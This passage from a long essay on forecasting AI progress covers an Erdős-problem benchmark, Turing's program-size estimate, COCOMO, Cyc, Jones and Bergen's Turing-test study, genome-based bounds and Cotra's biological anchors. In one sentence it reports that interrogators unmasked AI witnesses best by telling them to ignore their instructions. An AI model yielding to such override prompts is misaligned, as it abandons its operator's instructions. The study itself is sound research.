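Announcements like these give no success rate, since companies seldom disclose which problems their models failed to solve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore fixed a list of problems in advance. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős problems, picked 68 for their difficulty and importance from the 652 open in August 2026. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems,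 and the other models solved none.

Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate of roughly $2,000 for the computing that found its ten results, or $200 each. That estimate covers only the problems Astra solved and excludes the cost of writing formal proofs. Leaving out failed attempts lowers the estimated cost of solving a problem, just as leaving out open conjectures lowers the estimated time to solve one.

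Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 solved problems by 29 October, including solutions from outside Epoch. That is twelve more than on 1 September, when 63 were still open. At Hisano and Sornette's rate, the expected number for those two months is 0.1, so the problems were solved more than a hundred times faster. At this new pace, half of the remaining 51 would be solved by about May 2027. But many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release, which may have included work done over a much longer period. Two months are too short to establish a new rate, but they are enough to show that Hisano and Sornette's rate no longer describes problems of this kind.

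### Which problems fell first

Calude's original measure does not apply to four of the first five statements Astra resolved. The conjecture in Problem 1, for example, is that if a set of *n* whole numbers up to *N* has no two subsets with the same sum, then *N* must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. A single set can't refute this, because a smaller fraction might still work, so Astra had to show that no fraction works. Of the five, only the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which says that a graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size, could be refuted by a single finite counterexample.

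The length of a problem's statement in ordinary words isn't much help either. Adamczewski and Bloom describe each of the 68 problems in a sentence. The sentences for three of the five problems that Astra solved are longer than most, while the one for problem 1 is among the shorter ones. We would expect the opposite if problems with short statements were easier, although five cases are too few to settle the matter. Sentence length also leaves out most of a problem's content, which is in technical terms like "chromatic number" that a program would have to spell out.

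Problem 1 was solved even though it dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. The effort people have already spent on a problem also doesn't reliably show how hard it will be for a machine. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods, but the unit distance conjecture had been the subject of numerous papers. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls spending considerable time on two problems, and GPT 5.6 Pro solved each of them on its first attempt.

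The evidence for proof length as a predictor is slightly better. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom discuss, tests AI systems on problems whose contributors have found short proofs but not published them. In its second round, at least one of four systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, compared with Astra's two of 68. The comparison is rough, because First Proof accepts proofs in ordinary language and all its problems are known to be solvable. Unlike First Proof's contributors, a forecaster with an open problem doesn't know whether a short proof exists.

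The length of even a finished proof depends on which results it can cite. The OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, while the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. A $300 budget therefore favours problems whose proofs build on results already in Lean's library.

Repeated attempts give more information about how difficult a particular problem is. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each, and problem 126 in all four. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and two other problems in one of three attempts each. It failed all 172 attempts on 56 others. These differences are much too large to be luck. Cost divided by success rate is essentially Solomonoff's *t*/*p* in dollars, and for problem 74 it is about $159. For the problems Astra never solved, the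 attempts give only a rough lower limit on the cost, and that limit applies to one model with one set of tools.

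## Can the size of a program tell when machine intelligence will be written?

A forecaster can infer little about the length of a proof from the length of the conjecture. For computer programs, people have sometimes tried to estimate the length of the solution itself and compare it with how fast programmers work. Alan Turing did this in 1950 for a program that could pass as a person in conversation.

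In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with about 10^9 bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

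Turing based his figure of 10^9 bits on a guess about the brain. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He favored the lower ones and thought that most of the space held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if the imitation game required more than 10^9 bits, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits, and the computer he used at Manchester held about 165,000.

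Turing wrote about a thousand binary digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that pace every day for fifty years would produce 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000, or about 1.1 × 10^9, digits. He therefore estimated that about sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

This is the writing rule, except that Turing took the fifty years as given and solved for the number of workers. If the workers take weekends and holidays off, the job needs eighty of them, and if they also throw away half of what they write, it needs 160. The size of the program changes the answer far more. Turing's 10^9 is a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain. If he had used a tenth of the highest estimate instead, the job would have required six million workers.

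Turing wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a much simpler program, comparable to a child's mind, and teaching it. His calculation is still a useful estimate of what writing the whole program by hand would have taken, though he never forecast that sixty people would do it.

### How well does length predict the work in ordinary software?

In 1981 the software engineer Barry Boehm published COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which he had fitted to 63 completed projects. The basic version estimates a project's effort from the length of the program, and its duration from the effort:

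effort = *a* × *L*^*b*

schedule = 2.5 × effort^*c*

Here *L* is the length in thousands of lines, the effort is in person-months and the schedule in months. The constants depend on the type of project. Boehm called a project organic if a small team does familiar work, and embedded if the software has to meet tight constraints, as in air traffic control. Semi-detached projects lie in between.

Turing's 10^9 bits are 125 million bytes. If a line takes 40 bytes, which is only a plausible round figure, his program would have about 3.1 million lines. The table applies Boehm's equations to that length.

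| Project type | *a* | *b* | *c* | Effort | Schedule | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 2.4 | 1.05 | 0.38 | 930 person-years | 7.2 years | 130 |
| Semi-detached | 3.0 | 1.12 | 0.35 | 2,050 person-years | 7.2 years | 290 |
| Embedded | 3.6 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 4,700 person-years | 6.9 years | 680 |

Turing's sixty workers would have put in 3,000 person-years, which is within this range. His thousand bits a day come to about three lines, a pace that would have seemed reasonable to a manager thirty years later. The agreement is only rough because the range is wide and the number of bytes per line is a guess. With 20 bytes a line, the program would have twice as many lines and take slightly more than twice the effort.

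Boehm's equations also give a very different schedule from Turing's. They assume that a longer program gets a larger team, so a program ten times as long takes only about two and a half times as much time to finish. The effort rises more than tenfold, by a factor of 11 to 16, partly because more people have to coordinate their work.

Boehm found that the basic equations came within a factor of two of the actual effort for only 60 per cent of his projects. *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models* (Kemerer, 1986), a summary of a study published in full the following year, tested COCOMO and three competing models on projects they had not been fitted to. These were fifteen business systems from a national consulting firm. They averaged about 200,000 lines, and most were written in the programming language COBOL. Kemerer measured the error for each project by dividing the difference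 between estimated and actual effort by the actual effort.

The average errors ranged from 85 to 772 per cent, and many were between 500 and 600 per cent. An underestimate can't be wrong by more than 100 per cent on this measure, so errors of that size come from estimates that are far too high. A 600 per cent error means the estimate was seven times the actual effort.

The models did much better after Kemerer adjusted them to the firm's own records, and the best one explained 88 per cent of the variation in effort. But he had counted the lines in finished programs. A forecaster has to estimate that number before the program exists, and Kemerer warned that such estimates are likely to be much less accurate. He also concluded that the models did not capture what makes programmers productive.

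Boehm and others later revised COCOMO, partly because programmers had changed how they worked. A version from 2000, fitted to 161 projects, gave estimates within 30 per cent of the actual effort for three quarters of them. *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, which introduced the revised model, lists the kinds of software that had become hard to estimate, including programs assembled largely from ready-made components. The length of such a program is no longer a good guide to how much its developers had to write.

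Errors in estimated effort shrink when Boehm's equations convert effort into a schedule, so a sevenfold overestimate makes the schedule only about twice as long. The search rule is far more sensitive to error, since misjudging twenty bits can turn a year into a million years. *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation* (Boehm and Valerdi, 2008) describes how managers use the budgets and schedules from Boehm's equations to see whether a project is making satisfactory progress.

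All of this evidence comes from programs that people knew how to write. A bank that orders a payroll system can describe what it should do, and its programmers have usually written something similar. In 1950, nobody could have described the parts of a program that converses to sixty workers. Without that description, the workers could still have produced a thousand digits a day, but they couldn't have known whether the digits belonged in the program.

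### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), a project to write down by hand the knowledge a machine would need, on about the scale Turing had calculated. He thought that expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to problems such as medical diagnosis, failed outside their narrow fields because they lacked common sense. He believed programs that learn or read had the same weakness, since they needed a large stock of knowledge before they could learn much more.

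In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) used the size of a one-volume encyclopedia to estimate the work needed to build their system. The encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, translating the articles into the system's formal language would take about 150 person-years. The team planned to finish this in roughly a decade.

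Lenat and colleagues used the encyclopedia to find out what its readers already knew. They began with a three-sentence article on coke, the fuel made from coal. They recorded what it stated, such as that coke is grey and porous, and then looked for what the writer had left out. For example, if you split a piece of coke in half, each half is still a piece of coke. People must also value metal more than the ore and coke they use to make it, or they wouldn't make it. They had not expected common sense to involve so much economics and human motivation.

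The team saw that its estimate depended on how much of this unstated knowledge there was. In the autumn of 1985, an average article still required dozens of new common-sense entries. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles, because earlier entries would cover the rest. At three dozen entries per article, the whole encyclopedia would have needed about a million, whereas at the lower rate the last 25,000 articles would have added only 2,500. The estimate relied on a forecast of when new entries would become rare, and the team had no earlier project to base that forecast on.

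By 1995 the project had used about a hundred person-years. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that the staff had written roughly a million axioms about 100,000 concepts. Examples are that you have to be awake to eat, and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. He recalled that he and his colleagues had aimed for a million axioms from the start, and had expected that in the mid-1990s the system would begin to gather further knowledge by reading and learning. He wrote that it was now approaching this transition, and he had high hopes for the next ten years.

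The team had written about as many axioms as planned, on time and with about two thirds of the staff time estimated for the encyclopedia. The writing rule had worked in that respect, but it could not show whether a million axioms would be enough for the system to learn by itself.

Lenat himself called the number of axioms a red herring. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations, and one axiom stated, roughly, that someone in one occupation doesn't belong to another unless one occupation is a special case of the other. Without that axiom, the staff might have needed a million rules, such as "surgeons are rarely masons", to express the same knowledge. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the count depends on how cleverly someone has written the description.

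Cyc also had practical uses. In 1995 a prototype could check personnel records and flag an employee who had apparently been hired before being born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors would type a question and Cyc would find suitable patients for clinical studies and explain its reasoning. However, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), Wolfram admits that he never managed to use Cyc himself, although he considers it a "magnificent experiment".

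Cyc did not begin to learn independently. *Cyc*, Liu's obituary for the project, puts the project's total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over forty years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Liu's account of Lenat repeatedly predicting a breakthrough that never came.

Cyc's two thousand person-years over forty years average out to fifty people, close to the sixty in Turing's calculation. The amount of information may also have been similar. Picking one of 100,000 concepts takes 16.6 bits, so an axiom that names five of them takes about 83. Thirty million such axioms come to 2.5 × 10^9 bits, more than twice Turing's limit. The five concepts per axiom are a guess, and the staff may not have written every rule by hand. Cyc's builders were also not trying to win the imitation game. Still, their experience is the best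 available evidence on what Turing's sixty workers might have achieved, and it suggests that the number of digits wasn't the main obstacle.

The kind of knowledge that Cyc encoded is still useful for understanding language. In 1995 Lenat gave the example of a sentence in which police arrested demonstrators because "they" feared violence. "They" means the police, but it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were replaced with "advocated". He argued that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases, while a few facts about police and demonstrators made them trivial. Language models now usually get such sentences right after training on the statistics of a huge amount of text. They had to acquire the knowledge, as Lenat expected, but nobody had to write it as rules.

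### Did a machine pass Turing's test on time?

The hardware arrived when Turing expected. Around 2000, an ordinary home computer had about 10^9 bits of memory, but no program for it could play the imitation game to the standard he set.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game in what most scholars regard as its original form. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each round, an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, and picked the one they thought was human. They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games.

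Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with two sets of instructions. Both sets included recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human. One also described a persona, a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. For comparison, they included OpenAI's older GPT-4o, without the persona, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

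The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator correctly identified the human. Turing's forecast allowed at most 70.

| Machine | All | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 27 | 31 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 44 | 55 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 62 | 74 | 53 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 64 | 72 | 58 |
| ELIZA | 77 | 82 | 73 |
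| GPT-4o without persona | 79 | 83 | 75 |

With the persona, both models met Turing's standard easily. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of games, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They chose Llama in 56 per cent, which did not differ significantly from chance. Without the persona, both models met the standard overall but not among the students.

Turing's threshold of 70 per cent is lenient, as ELIZA's result shows. Interrogators recruited through Prolific were right in 53 of 73 games against ELIZA. If two of those verdicts had been wrong, their success rate would have fallen below 70 per cent, and ELIZA, a program of a few hundred lines, would have passed in that group. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

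One might object that the models succeeded because of the persona they were given. Jones and Bergen reply that ELIZA's success is likewise owed to its programmers, and that a company could train the same behaviour into a model. The lines describing the personality and style run to fewer than 800 characters, which is about 4,000 bits in a five-bit teletype code, or four days' work at Turing's pace. Such a short text had so large an effect only because the models could already hold a conversation.

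Another objection is that the models won with superficial tricks such as leaving out full stops. Jones and Bergen argue that tricks alone can't be enough, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person it competes with. This argument is less convincing if interrogators judge by superficial signs, as many did. The interrogators most often cited the witness's writing style as the reason for their choice. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they made a strange remark or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried that.

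Jones and Bergen describe the game as a test of how humanlike a machine is, rather than a direct test of intelligence. They suggest that longer conversations, expert interrogators or rewards for correct answers might make it harder. Those changes would matter to someone who wants to measure intelligence, but machines have passed the test under the conditions Turing specified in his forecast, which were an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning.

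By this test, Turing's date was about 25 years too early. Some would say 14, because in 2014 organisers at the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had met the standard. It convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human, but it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave them a reason to excuse its mistakes. Either way, the forecast was respectable, given that computers at the time held less information than a short book.

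### What people wrote and what the machine learned

Turing's figure for the program's size was less accurate than his date. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, the numbers that determine its output. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, or 6,500 times Turing's limit. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5.

A working example gives only an upper bound on the information required, and Llama's weights hold much that the game doesn't need, such as the ability to write software and translate between languages. The successful persona knew little about the world and was told not to pretend otherwise. When interrogators chose a witness as the human because it *didn't* know something, they were right more often than with most other reasons. A far smaller model might therefore pass, and 10^9 bits could still be enough.

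Knowing the exact size of Llama's weights in 1950 would have made Turing's forecast far worse, because sixty workers at his pace would have needed about 300,000 years to write them. His date was fairly accurate because he underestimated the size and because people did not have to write most of the system.

They wrote the program that trains the model. During training, the computer repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with what follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. nanoGPT, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains a small language model this way in about 600 lines. At 40 bytes a line, that is 192,000 bits, slightly more than the Manchester computer could store.

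| What people would write | Bits | Time for sixty workers at Turing's pace |
|---|---|---|
| A small program that trains a language model | 2 × 10^5 | 3 days |
| Turing's program | 10^9 | 46 years |
| Cyc's 30 million rules, at 83 bits each | 2.5 × 10^9 | 114 years |
| The weights of Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5 × 10^12 | 300,000 years |

The first row leaves out the code needed to coordinate thousands of processors when training a model as large as Llama. It also leaves out the software libraries that even nanoGPT relies on, which have millions of lines. Counting all this code could bring the total to Turing's 10^9 bits or more, although people wrote much of it for other purposes. The total would still be a small fraction of the size of the weights.

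Turing had described this division of labour. He wrote that an adult mind results from its initial state, its education and its other experience. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If the mechanism was simple enough, people could program it, and he assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He also expected that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine.

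Turing argued that if a teacher can communicate with a machine only through rewards and punishments, the machine can't receive more bits of information than the number of rewards and punishments. To convey 10^9 bits, the teacher would have to give one every second, day and night, for about 32 years. Turing concluded that the machine also needed a channel for language.

For language models, that channel is mostly existing text. Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At four characters per token, someone who wrote 10,000 characters every working day would need about 25 million years to produce that much. Even if programs generated part of the text and some of it repeats, writing it took an enormous amount of human work. People had already done that work for their own reasons, so a forecast of how long programmers will be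 busy doesn't include it.

The length of the training program isn't a good measure of the work either. Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine on the first try. He proposed to build one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution but hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that is likely to help. Researchers spent decades on such experiments before arriving at today's language models, and most of what they tried is missing from the final code. A short program can be very hard to find, so this part of the problem calls for the search rule. Some forecasters have used the human genome to put a limit on how much there was to find, since it is the closest thing to a written description of Turing's child.

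Teaching a machine also took far more computing than Turing foresaw. He thought computers probably didn't need to be any faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Meta says training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At a thousand operations a second, roughly the speed of the machines Turing knew, the same training would take more than 10^15 years.

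With hindsight, this number gives a better forecast than the size of the program does. To complete the training in a hundred days, a computer has to be about 4 × 10^15 times faster than one that performs a thousand operations a second, which takes 52 doublings. If speed doubles every 18 months from 1950, computers reach that speed in 2028, four years after Meta released the model. If it doubles every two years, they reach it in 2054. In 1950 nobody knew the doubling time, and nobody could have known how many operations the training would take, because the method did not exist yet.

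## Does the human genome limit how much must be discovered?

Human babies are a working precedent for Turing's machine that learns like a child. A baby's brain grows from a fertilised egg, whose genome has a known length. Some forecasters have used this length to put an upper limit on how much people would have to discover to build a machine that learns as well as a person.

1. The genome specifies how a brain develops, and a newborn's brain can go on to learn what adults know.
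2. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so holds two bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 million bytes.
3. Much of the genome is repetitive or has nothing to do with the brain.
4. The design of a brain that can learn therefore fits into a modest number of bytes.

### Kurzweil's million lines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this argument. Gizmodo's *Reverse Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* reported his calculation in 2010. He put the genome at three billion base pairs, or about 800 million bytes (exactly 750 million). Removing redundancy and compressing the rest would leave 50 million bytes. He assigned about half of that to the brain, or 25 million bytes, equivalent to a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain. In an earlier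 essay, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil had put the useful content of the whole genome at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word.

Compression alone leaves the genome far larger than 50 million bytes. Its repeated sequences have collected different mutations, and the best DNA compressors still need about 1.6 bits per base pair, or some 620 million bytes in total. The 50 million figure is easier to defend if we count only the sequence that natural selection preserves, which biologists commonly estimate at 5 to 15 per cent of the genome, or 39 to 116 million bytes. The brain's share is a guess, since many genes serve both the brain and other organs.

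Under the writing rule, these uncertainties would matter little. Boehm's equations give 280 to 1,200 person-years for a million lines, and a schedule of about four and a half years. Turing's sixty workers would need nine years to write 25 million bytes. Kurzweil allowed much longer because he based his date on a different trend. In an interview quoted by Econlib (2005), he observed that the resolution of brain scans was doubling roughly every year, and called it conservative to expect effective models of the brain by the mid-2020s. In 2010 he expected people to understand the brain's basic principles of operation within two decades. The genome argument only made the task look small enough to finish by such a date.

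Neuroscientists still have no working model of a whole human brain, so the earlier forecast was too optimistic. The later one will be hard to grade even in 2030. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that "basic functions" is vague enough for Kurzweil to claim success at any time.

### What the genome leaves out

The biologist PZ Myers attacks the first premise in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He argues that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for how cells respond to their surroundings, not the brain's design, and that a brain takes shape as billions of these cells interact. Myers calls the genome the data and the organism's development the program.

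One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. He estimated that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes. But biologists had to learn by experiment, not from those bytes, that RHEB helps to regulate cell growth through its effects on other proteins. Myers predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to derive all the functions of an unknown protein from its sequence. He was right, although late that year DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted the shapes of many proteins, a first step that he had described as unsolved.

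Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He had used the genome's size to answer people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. He also pointed to repetition in the brain. The cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complex module about a billion times.

Myers (2010) argued in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that the information in the initial seed doesn't limit the complexity of the result if later interactions keep adding information to the process. We can't work out how much information is in Microsoft Word by counting the transistors in an Intel processor. He added that each neuron in the cortex has its own shape and connections, which the genome doesn't specify.

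The processor analogy is a good objection to the idea that an adult's knowledge can be derived from the genome, but a weaker objection to Kurzweil's claim, which is about a brain that has yet to learn. Chance also adds detail to the brain during development, but a designer need not reproduce that detail, since identical twins have the same genome and differently wired brains, and both learn to talk.

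Myers's point about cells is harder to answer, because only a living cell can read a genome. To run it on a computer, someone would have to add a compiler that describes how cells, proteins and a womb behave, and nobody has measured how long that would be. The 775 million bytes therefore limit the description of a learning brain given the biological machinery, but not what an engineer without that machinery has to write.

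### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome is far too short to list the brain's connections. A human brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and at least 10^14 connections. Naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing every connection's target would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome holds. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is long enough to list its connections. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,500 connections, which would take about 62,000 bits to list, and its genome holds about 200 million bits.

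In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck. He argued that animals owe much less to learning than AI researchers tend to assume, since a spider hunts without lessons and a foal walks within hours of birth. The wiring for these abilities must be present at birth and follow from rules short enough to fit into the genome. Zador thought the limited space could be useful, because it favours general rules that apply to many circuits over details that help in only one situation.

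He and his colleagues later tested the idea on artificial neural networks, using a small network as the genome and a large one as the brain. The small network calculated the strength of each connection in the large one from labels for the two neurons being connected. The small network could be several orders of magnitude smaller than the list of strengths it produced, and before any training of its own, the large network could still perform almost as well as a fully trained one. On the harder tasks, it was also better at learning something new afterwards.

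Short descriptions of capable networks exist, at least for tasks such as recognising images. But the researchers found theirs by training on the same kind of data that an ordinary network needs, so they still had to do the search. If Zador is right, a child's experience is also a poor measure of how much a machine must learn, because evolution supplied part of the result before birth.

### How long a search for the genome would take

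Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, far too many to find by blind search. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth. If each creature counts as one attempt, evolution could have found 100 to 133 bits by blind search.

Evolution got much further because natural selection acted on small changes one at a time, and each generation started from what had already worked. Nervous systems are about 600 million years old. If all 200 million bits have accumulated since then, the average rate is one bit every three years. Evolution replaced one impossible jump with many small ones, as Solomonoff's training sequences do.

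Engineers don't know the intermediate designs, and they would need a test that identifies a slightly better brain. In evolution, the whole natural world served as that test, and nobody had to build it. A forecast therefore needs an estimate of how much work a search guided by such a test takes.

### The genome as a parameter count

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made such an estimate for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know how much computing it would take to train a transformative model, one that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her unit was the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. She used the formula

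training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α.

*F* is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the equivalent of one second of human thinking. *H* is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds that must pass before the trainer can tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. *P* is the number of parameters, or weights. The remaining factor, *K* × *P*^α, is how many horizons of experience the model needs. Cotra estimated *K* and α from existing models, and put α at about 0.8.

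For her genome anchor, she assumed that a transformative model would need one parameter for each byte of the genome, or 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. The model would run at 10^16 operations per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. She set the horizon between one and 32 years, with an average of about five, because in evolution it takes roughly a generation for the benefit of a change to show. Her median result was 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which implies about 1.7 billion horizons of experience, or slightly more than two for each parameter.

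This formula is far less sensitive to size than the search rule, since doubling the parameters multiplies the training compute by only about 1.7. Replacing the whole genome with Kurzweil's 25 million bytes would lower Cotra's result by a factor of about 15, or about four halvings. The sensitivity is low because the formula assumes that such a model can be trained like an ordinary neural network, with each example showing how to improve the parameters.

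Cotra doubted that assumption. An ordinary network performs between one and a hundred operations per parameter at each step, whereas her genome-sized model would have to perform millions. Researchers would need to understand how the genome produces a brain, or invent something equally compact without that understanding. Even then, nobody knew whether present training methods could search among such designs. Her formula therefore accounts for training but not for discovering a suitable architecture, a gap similar to the one Myers had pointed out.

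Cotra found another interpretation more plausible. An ordinary, much larger network might learn most things from short exercises, and the genome's size might indicate how many long exercises it also needed. However, a mouse's genome is about as long as a human's. On similar assumptions, Cotra calculated that it would cost only $2.25 million to train a machine that learns new games the way a mouse-sized brain might. Nobody had built such a machine by 2020 despite various attempts, which she considered substantial evidence against the genome anchor. She gave the anchor a probability of 10 per cent.

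### Evolution's total as an upper bound

Cotra also estimated how much computing evolution had done. Nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 operations a second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10^25 operations a second, or 10^41 over the whole period.

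She thought it about 90 per cent likely that this amount or less would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, partly because machines had already learned some skills with far less computation than evolution took to produce them in animals. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, took about 10^23 operations, fewer than evolution performed in one second, by her estimate. Engineers can also use smaller populations and clearer tests than nature does.

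In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt use a thermodynamic argument to suggest an alternative bound of 1.79 × 10^40, which differs from Cotra's figure by only 2.5 doublings. Shulman and Bostrom give a far wider range, estimating that simulating 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending on how much detail each neuron requires. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 performed 10^16. At the pace they cite, a tenfold increase every 6.7 years, a machine would reach the low end of the range after a century and the high end after almost 190 years.

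They believed engineers could avoid much of this work, since evolution wasn't directed at intelligence and much of its selection was for other traits, such as resistance to parasites. They couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. However, their range and Cotra's total both leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and an environment, which would increase both.

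### Was Earth lucky?

The total work evolution did is an upper bound only if that much work would usually produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom ask how we could know this. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Everyone who wonders about the question would still live on a planet where it evolved, so we would observe the same thing as if intelligence evolved almost everywhere.

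Luck at odds of one in 10^1000 is equivalent to about 3,300 bits of search. Someone who reran Earth's history on a computer could not count on the same luck. Even if one planet in a million had Earth's luck, the expected computation would rise from Cotra's 10^41 operations to 10^47.

Whether our existence is evidence about these odds depends on a dispute in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss that decides how many people will exist, each in a numbered room. Heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of everyone who exists. Everyone created by heads is in those ten rooms, but only 1 per cent of the people created by tails are, so the chance of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also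 favours tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption makes it far more likely that intelligence evolves easily, since that would produce more observers like us. In the example, it favours common intelligence over the one-in-10^1000 alternative by a factor of 10^1000, which would outweigh almost any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no observation. Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved doesn't by itself favour either hypothesis, so we need other evidence.

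Complex learning and tool use evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and crows and elephants also developed their abilities separately from us. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, however unlikely that was, but it didn't have to evolve in other lineages too. That it did makes it less likely that the path from simple nervous systems to clever animals required extreme luck. This evidence doesn't show how hard it was to get the first neurons, which evolved only once, or to go from an elephant's abilities to a human's.

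The timing of a success also gives a clue to how many hard steps it required. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and whose attempts we hear about only if they succeed. In the successful attempts, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours will have taken about as long as one that normally takes ten, so we can't tell from the times how hard the hard locks were. But the more hard locks there are, the closer to the deadline the last one tends to open. If there are *n* hard locks, the chance of finishing within a fraction *f* of the available time, given success, is *f*^*n*.

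Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion, so intelligence appeared after about 80 per cent of the available time. If intelligence requires seven hard steps, 21 per cent of the planets that produce it would do so this early. With twenty steps, about 1 per cent would, and with a hundred, fewer than one in a billion. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that luck can't have sped up hundreds of separate steps. They also infer that at most one hard step is likely in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

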